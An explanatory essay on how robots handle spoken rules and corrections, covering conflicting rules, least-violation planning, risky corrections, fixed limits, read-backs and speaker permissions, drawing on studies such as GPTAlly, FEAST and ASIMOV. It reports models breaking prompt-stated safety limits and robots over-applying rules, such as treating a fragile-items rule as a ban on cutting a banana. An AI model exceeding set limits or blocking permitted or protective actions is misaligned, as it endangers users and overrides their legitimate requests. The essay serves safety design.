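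In simulated household tasks with up to five rules, GPT-4 followed all the rules in 56 per cent of runs when given them only as text. With the safety chip and expert-checked translations, it followed them all in every run. Without the expert check, it did so in 84 per cent of runs in one set of tasks and 94 per cent in the other. On a physical Spot robot with more than five rules, GPT-4 broke a rule in every run when given only text, and in no runs with the safety chip. These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the gap may be smaller with current models.

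Yang and colleagues don't report checking a new rule against the old ones before accepting it. For the main simulated tests, they chose rules that the robot could follow while completing its task. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task itself. The system with the safety chip stopped the task without entering a forbidden state, while the two systems without it carried on and broke the rules. Stopping is good behaviour once a conflict has arisen, but it leaves the user's task unfinished.

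A check on acceptance could use the same kind of automaton in three steps:

1. The robot translates the new rule and a person confirms the translation.
2. It joins the new rule to the old ones and looks for any behaviour that satisfies them all. "Always keep the lamp on" and "always keep the lamp off" would fail here.
3. It adds the map and each of its regular tasks, such as "eventually reach the kitchen", and looks again.

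The rules about the rug and the plants pass the second step because a robot that never leaves its charger obeys both, so the conflict appears only in the third step. The check is reliable only if the translations and the map are right and the robot knows which tasks it will have to do. It also has to be repeated, because plants grow and people leave boxes in corridors.

### Breaking the least important rule

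If the robot has to act despite a conflict, it can look for the plan that violates its rules least. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) gave each rule a reward and searched for the plan whose satisfied rules had the highest total reward. Their motivating example is a car that leaves its lane to get round a parked car, because avoiding a collision matters more than keeping to the lane.

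Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot suspend a rule for a limited time. At every step, the robot chooses whether to keep or suspend each rule, and each suspension adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight. A penalty t steps in the future is multiplied by 0.99ᵗ. They tested this on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four rules: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and don't let people be injured (40,000).

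| Situation | Option | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A puddle that would damage the robot | **Wait three steps until it evaporates** | 2.97 |
| | Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Broken glass, and no way to warn the person | Leave it for one step | At least 5,001 |
| | **Vacuum it up** | 200 |
| Broken glass, and a person on the phone | **Interrupt to warn them, then leave the glass** | 103.96 |
| | Vacuum it up | 200 |

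The robot chose the options in bold. The puddle is a useful model for a rule whose reason will soon disappear. If the robot knows the rug is only drying, it can wait instead of driving over it.

The last choice depends on how much the robot discounts later steps. If it leaves the glass, the room stays dirty forever, but because each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the total penalty is only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. With a factor of 0.996, the same formula would give about 254 for the warning, and the robot would damage itself instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future violations is debatable. A user who set the four weights would probably not expect the discount factor to affect the choice too.

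The method also needs the rules, the weights and the effects of every action in advance. Its computation grows exponentially with the number of rules. Four rules give 16 combinations of kept and suspended rules for each ordinary action, and 20 rules give more than a million.

Halder and colleagues keep a strict order of rules but make it faster to compute. They round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combine the levels into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading position. With decimal digits, for example, collisions could come first, leaving the lane second and delay third. A plan with levels 0, 2 and 7 becomes 027, one with 0, 3 and 0 becomes 030, and one with only a slight collision becomes 100. An ordinary solver that minimizes this number picks 027, which respects the order. Because of the rounding, the planner ignores differences within a level.

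In the corridor, the robot is 20 cm short of space. Suppose each 10 cm on the rug costs 3 points, each 10 cm inside the plants' margin costs 1, and a missed delivery costs 20 (illustrative figures again):

| Option | Rug | Plants | Delivery | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive 20 cm onto the rug | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Drive 20 cm into the plants' margin | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

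With weights, the robot passes close to the plants. With a strict ranking that puts the rug first, then the plants, then the delivery, the robot doesn't move, because only staying still breaks neither rule. If the delivery ranks above the plants, the robot passes close to them again. A ranking therefore has to include the task as well as the rules.

Least-violation planning suits the corridor because it suspends one rule in one place and keeps both in memory. It suits prohibitions less well, because a rule that the planner may break for a penalty is a soft constraint, even if the user meant it as a hard one. A robot could exclude hard constraints from this trade-off and stop when they conflict. Ranking rules in a strict order protects the top rule from those below it, even if the robot has misunderstood the top rule. If the robot took "stay off the rug" to cover half the hallway and ranked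 it first, it would break any lower rule to avoid that half.

### Asking the user

The user can often settle a conflict in one sentence if the robot can describe it. The best time to ask is when a new rule fails the check on acceptance, because the person who gave it is still there. The robot could ask, "If I keep that far from the plants and off the rug, I can't get to the kitchen. May I pass closer to the plants there?" This states both rules and the consequence, and proposes a limited exception. The household assistant EgoAsk already asks for clarification in such cases.

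Asking a question also helps the robot tell a change of mind from a disagreement, as long as it knows who gave the old rule. If the same person gave both rules, the robot can ask whether the new one replaces the old one. If someone else gave the old rule, the person present may not be entitled to cancel it, and the robot may have to keep it until it can ask that other person. When nobody is available, the robot needs a default, such as obeying both rules and leaving the delivery undone.

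A robot that has broken a rule can say so afterwards. In the sample dialogue from *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, a person asks the shop robot which rules it broke, and the robot replies that it did not leave while holding the watch. An answer like this lets a user notice a bad ranking or a rule that no longer makes sense.

The robot could periodically ask whether rules still apply when the reason for them may have gone. With 40 stored rules and one question about each every three months, it would ask a question roughly every two days, which many people would find tiresome. It could instead ask only about rules that have recently forced a long detour or stopped a task. A rule about a rug that the robot never needs to cross can harmlessly stay in memory.

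## Corrections that make the robot less safe, and the checks against them

A robot can understand a correction, store it correctly and find no conflict with its other rules, and still become more dangerous by obeying it. Safety also depends on what the rule makes the robot do, and sometimes on whether the speaker should have been allowed to change the rule.

### Four ways a correction can raise the risk

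A correction can relax a limit. Suppose a user says "you can go faster near me", and the arm doubles its speed from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s. If it brakes at 1 m/s² (an illustrative value), its stopping distance grows from about 3 to 12.5 cm, and it would hit a hand with four times the energy. Robots can already act on such requests. In a demonstration from *ExTraCT* (2024), a feeding robot scooped faster after "Feed faster" and took more food after "Feed me bigger bites". Bigger bites increase the risk of choking for someone who has trouble swallowing.

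A correction can also protect an object but endanger a person. Suppose a robot is carrying hot coffee and the user is sitting on its left. The direct path over the laptop is 80 cm long, a detour to the left is 110 cm, and a detour to the right is 125 cm. After the correction "not over the laptop", a planner that considers only the laptop and the path length chooses the left detour, which takes the coffee over the user's lap. This can happen without any misattribution, because the robot can learn the right rule about the laptop and still have no rule for keeping hot drinks away from people.

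A rule learned from a correction can block an action that would protect someone. If a user says "don't touch the stove" as the arm reaches for a hot pan, the robot may store a general ban that later forbids it from turning off a burner someone left on. Misheard or ambiguous sentences can cause similar problems. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) reports that ambiguous commands led to unintended behaviour in an earlier feeding robot that took instructions in ordinary language.

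Finally, the speaker may have no authority to change the rule. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. One has a breathing tube in the throat and has to eat slowly. If a dinner guest tells that person's robot to speed up, the robot should not obey, however clear the instruction is.

Experiments show that spoken corrections can make a robot move faster and that a spoken rule can apply too widely, as when the "exercise station" covered most of a room. The examples of the lap, the burner and the dinner guest are inferred from how these systems work, with no figures for how often such things happen. Limits that guard against honest mistakes also offer some protection when people give a robot harmful instructions on purpose.

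### How GPTAlly turns confidence into distance

Bastin, Hasegawa and colleagues, in *GPTAlly*, deliberately let a user's words change how cautious a robot arm is. The user and the arm pick up cubes at the same table while a camera tracks the user's body. Whisper transcribes remarks such as "I am not confident with robots, please be careful", and GPT-4 turns them into a factor between 0 and 2. A factor of 0 stands for a very confident user, and 2 for someone who wants the arm to stay still while they share the workspace. The system then calculates

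danger score = S(factor × danger).

Here "danger" combines the arm's speed with its distance from the nearest part of the user's body, and S converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The score is lower when the arm is moving away from the user. The arm stops if the score exceeds 0.8.

The user can also say whether they prefer the arm to wait, withdraw or go for a different cube after a stop. GPT-4 can suggest the new position too. The threshold of 0.8, the manufacturer's limits and the check on the suggested position stay fixed. That check requires the position to be inside the workspace and not in the user's direction.

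The fixed threshold protects less than it seems to, because the factor changes the score before the system compares it with 0.8. Suppose S is the standard curve 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and, at a given speed, the danger is 3 minus 4 times the distance in metres. These illustrative figures give the following stopping distances:

| Factor | Distance at which the arm stops |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 52 cm |
| 1 | 40 cm |
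| 0.5 | 6 cm |
| 0 | No stop before contact |

GPTAlly's actual curve may differ, but with any curve, a factor of 0 removes speed and distance from the score. A speech recognizer that misses the "not" in "I am not confident" would also shift the factor in the dangerous direction.

Letting words make the arm more cautious makes sense because, as Bastin and colleagues point out, anxious people may hesitate or move erratically, which makes a collision more likely. But the arm needs the same distance to stop however safe the person feels. A minimum factor would limit the harm. If GPT-4 could not go below 0.8, the arm in the example would always stop at least 32 cm away.

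In the first test, 32 people and GPT-4 each chose factors for 12 remarks, and GPT-4's choices followed a trend similar to the human average. This suggests that GPT-4 can estimate how safe someone feels, which can differ from how safe they are. The participants answered online forms with diagrams and videos, and one person did all the physical demonstrations, so the ratings don't come from people working beside the arm.

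Satisfaction was similar for factors of 0.5 and 1.5. Bastin and colleagues conclude that at least 75 per cent of the ratings were above neutral. However, their evidence is that the 75th percentile was above neutral, which only shows that about a quarter or more of the ratings were.

In a second test, the researchers halted the arm in 24 situations and checked whether GPT-4 chose the action that the user's instructions required. Its accuracy averaged about 80 per cent, with a few results below 50. Bastin and colleagues say the system suits settings where errors have minimal consequences. One of their test instructions ended with "Never withdraw", which would be a bad rule if the arm had stopped against someone's hand.

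Thirty people also rated three ways for the robot to withdraw, but the paper is inconsistent about which one they rated highest. According to the text, it was the method that ignored the user's words, but according to a figure caption, it was the one in which GPT-4 chose the position directly. The participants rated obeying the command as more important than always moving away from the user, which is a reason not to base the safety limit on user satisfaction.

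### What each check can catch

Designers can add several checks between a correction and a lasting change in behaviour. This table gives the likely effect of each check on the four cases, judged from the check's design rather than from tests.

| Check | "Faster near me" | Hot cup over the user | Ban on touching the stove | Dinner guest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limit | Catches it | Only if a limit covers hot liquids near people | Misses it | Limits the harm |
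| Reading the rule back | Misses it, because the user meant it | Only if the robot describes the new path | Catches it if the user notices | Misses it |
| Asking when uncertain | Rarely helps | Rarely helps | Helps if the robot doubts the scope | Misses it |
| Trying the rule in simulation | Catches it if the simulation includes people | Catches it if the simulation includes people | Only if someone simulates the burner | Limits the harm |
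| Log of rules | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards, if it shows the motion | Helps if someone reads it in time | Helps afterwards |
| Permissions by speaker | Misses it if the user may loosen the rule | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the robot recognizes the speaker |

### Limits that words cannot loosen

Instead of scaling a danger score, a robot can store the designers' limit and the user's limit separately and apply the stricter one:

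speed near a person = min(fixed limit, user's limit).

Suppose the fixed limit is 0.25 m/s and the user has asked for 0.1 m/s. "You can go faster near me" might raise the user's limit to 0.5 m/s, but the arm would still go no faster than 0.25 m/s. The user can therefore undo earlier requests for caution without changing the fixed limit. If corrections could only lower the user's limit, five requests of "slower, please", each cutting it by 20 per cent, would permanently leave the arm at about a third of its original speed.

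Jenamani and colleagues use bounded settings in FEAST, an arm that helps people eat, drink and wipe their mouths. It handles a request in three steps:

1. GPT-4o translates the request into changes to the robot's behaviour trees, which are diagrams of the steps in each skill. If the output has the wrong form or names a setting that doesn't exist, the system prompts the model again, up to three times.
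2. A program checks each change. A new value must lie within its permitted range, such as low, medium or high for speed. The only steps the model may add are a pause, a wait for a gesture and a retreat.
3. If the changes pass, the system makes them. GPT-4o then summarizes the result for the user, including any failure.

A misreading of "feed me as fast as you can" can set the speed no higher than "high". FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 kinds of request that came up in the interviews, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier systems, so bounded changes still leave users plenty of choice. That count measures flexibility, but safety depends on how well the designers chose the ranges, and the right range may differ between users. For example, "high" could be too fast for the person with the breathing tube.

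Users cannot change some of FEAST's safeguards through language. The fork's holder breaks under excessive force, which leaves only the fork tip in the user's mouth. If the camera detects a head outside the expected zone, such as a caregiver's head behind the user, the arm goes into a safe state. The user also has an emergency stop button.

A limit that exists only as text in a prompt is much weaker. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with ASIMOV-2.0, a physical safety benchmark. The prompt stated a limit, such as a maximum of 10 kg per arm, and the model had to point to the objects in an image that the robot could safely handle. A single point on a forbidden object counted as a violation. Across 164 pairs of limits and images, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google violated the limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

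These were models from September 2025. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 Google's safest robotics model yet at following safety constraints, but gives no figures. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop work when they detect a person in their operating area, but cautions that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Fixed limits therefore belong in a controller that the language model cannot edit.

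Tightening a rule is not always safe either. A ban on touching the stove would stop the robot from turning off a burner, yet a system that accepts every tighter rule would accept it. Designers could list protective actions that no correction may forbid, such as stopping, backing away or turning off a burner. These actions need limits too. FEAST lets users add a retreat only from tested arm positions, presumably because a retreat from an awkward position could hit something or someone.

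### Reading the rule back and asking when uncertain

Before it stores a rule, the robot can repeat it to the user, including its scope: "I'll never touch the stove, even to turn it off. Is that right?" The words "even to turn it off" matter most, because a user who hears only "I'll never touch the stove" may agree without realizing that the rule stops the robot from turning off a burner. For a forbidden region, a picture is better. A user who saw the "exercise station" region drawn over most of the room would probably reject it at once.

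FEAST summarizes a change only after making it. This is quick, and it works well enough for a minor change such as a slightly longer pause. Before adding a lasting prohibition or loosening a limit, the robot should ask the user and wait for an answer. Too many confirmations can also be a problem, though. One person in the FEAST interviews said that having to wait after pressing a switch would make them feel no longer in control.

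Expert review of the translated rules in Yang and colleagues' safety chip made the robot safer. It also raised the share of completed tasks from 76 to 98 per cent in one set of simulated tests and from 88 to 98 per cent in the other. Mistranslated rules had been blocking legitimate actions, which is also the problem with the stove. But the reviewers were experts in temporal logic, so the result is little evidence of how well an ordinary user would spot an error in a spoken summary.

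A read-back also has to describe the robot's new path, because an accurate restatement of the correction can leave out a danger. "I'll keep the coffee away from the laptop" doesn't tell the person that the coffee will now pass over their lap. To say "I'll take the coffee around the left, over your lap," the robot has to plan the new path and check what lies under it before asking the person to confirm.

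Another approach is to ask only when the robot is unsure. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues presented in 2023, has a language model score several possible actions and asks a person for help when more than one scores above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off from examples with known answers, much as AnySafe does for images. If the cut-off is 20 per cent and the robot gives "never touch the stove" 55 per cent and "don't touch the hot pan" 40 per cent, it asks. But this check can miss a correction that is clear but dangerous to obey. If the robot gives "not over the laptop" 97 per cent, it doesn't ask, and it carries the coffee over the user's lap.

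Newer tests evaluate actions as well as words. Parada describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human intervention when it is uncertain. The announcement doesn't include success rates for Google's own model on these tests.

### Trying the rule before storing it

A robot could simulate its regular tasks with and without the new rule and compare the results. In the laptop example, it would find that the cup now spends a second or two above a person. It could then take the right-hand detour or ask what to do. The simulation must include people and treat hot liquid above them as a hazard, or the new path will look like an improvement.

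The simulation should also include tasks that already go well, since the harm in Kwon and colleagues' microwave test appeared only in those tasks. Rare emergencies are harder to cover. For example, simulating a week of ordinary cooking would never reveal that the robot can't turn off a forgotten burner.

A language model can help by inventing such cases. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) did this for robot constitutions, which are lists of plain-language rules that the system adds to a model's prompt. For each rule, the model invents a situation in which the rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to handle it, and repeats the process. For example, a rule against injuring people would forbid life-saving surgery, so the amendment tells the robot to minimize harm.

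The researchers measured how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. Amendments helped one constitution and seem to have hurt another:

| Rounds of amendment | Asimov's Three Laws: agreement | 32 generated rules: agreement | 32 generated rules: length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 85.1% | 79.1% | 2,990 |
| 1 | 83.0% | 84.4% | 5,813 |
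| 2 | 83.0% | 83.8% | 9,852 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33,776 |
| 10 | 81.5% | 85.7% | 66,803 |

The benchmark has about 1,100 human labels, so differences of a point or two could be chance. The generated rules gained more than that, but most of the gain came in the first round, while their text grew more than twentyfold over ten rounds.

The model agreed with people 83.6 per cent of the time without a constitution, and 87.7 per cent of the time with the constitution that the researchers ranked highest. (The 84.3 per cent in the paper's abstract is lower because it averages in a stress test with a deliberately unreliable model.) The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model without a constitution answered a vaguer question. Even so, a constitution seems to improve a model's judgment modestly, but not enough to replace a fixed limit.

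In a live demonstration, the model applied a sensible rule about fragile items too broadly, treating it as a ban on cutting a banana. That error was harmless, but the same kind of error could stop a robot from breaking a glass panel to reach a fire extinguisher. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a model has to interpret rules with common sense and that people should review a constitution before use.

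Invented cases also help only if the model judges them correctly. In tests by Jindal and colleagues, the best models averaged 92.3 per cent accuracy at identifying the likely type of injury in written scenarios. The top score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was only 74 per cent. Checking a correction requires judging changes in risk, because the robot has to predict what the rule will change.

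### Inspecting rules and deciding who may change them

Some bad rules will pass every check, so users need a way to find and delete them. FEAST logs its actions, perceptions and safety checks, including rejected changes. Users can ask why the robot did something or what it would do in another situation. If someone thinks to ask "what would you do if I left the stove on?", the answer could expose the ban on touching the stove before it causes harm.

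A log is useful only if it is short enough to read. The constitution that Sermanet and colleagues ranked highest has 297,982 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, and would take more than three hours to read. A household log would be easier to use if each entry also showed when the rule last changed the robot's behaviour. A user who wondered why the robot had started carrying coffee over the sofa could then quickly find the laptop rule.

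Deleting a rule can be as dangerous as adding one, so both need permissions. A feeding robot could, for example, divide them like this:

| Speaker | What they may change |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone in the room | Stop, pause or slow the robot for now |
| The person eating | Speed, bite size and order of food, within their own ranges |
| The person eating together with a clinician | The ranges |
| The manufacturer | Force limits and the emergency stop |

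The guest could then slow the robot down but not speed it up. Restrictions from guests would expire after the meal unless the person eating confirmed them, so a visitor couldn't leave behind a permanent ban. The robot would have to recognize voices reliably and should treat an unknown voice as a guest's. Permissions don't stop a bad request from someone entitled to make it, so the ranges still have to be safe.

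Benchmarks can't determine who belongs in which row. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, argues that good results on the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark do not establish what a particular robot is authorized to do at a particular site. Someone responsible for the site has to decide that.

These studies use formal standards mainly as a source of limits and design principles. Jindal and colleagues based their constraints partly on ISO 10218-1:2025, which covers the physical hazards of industrial robots, and on ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people. Jenamani and colleagues place FEAST within the scope of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots.

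Yang and colleagues come closest to addressing who may approve a change. They read IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of industrial control systems, as requiring the person who checks a translated rule to know the formal language it is written in. On that reading, a user's "yes" to a spoken summary would not be enough to change a safety limit, though it could still change how the robot behaves within limits an expert has approved. They don't claim that their own system meets the standard.
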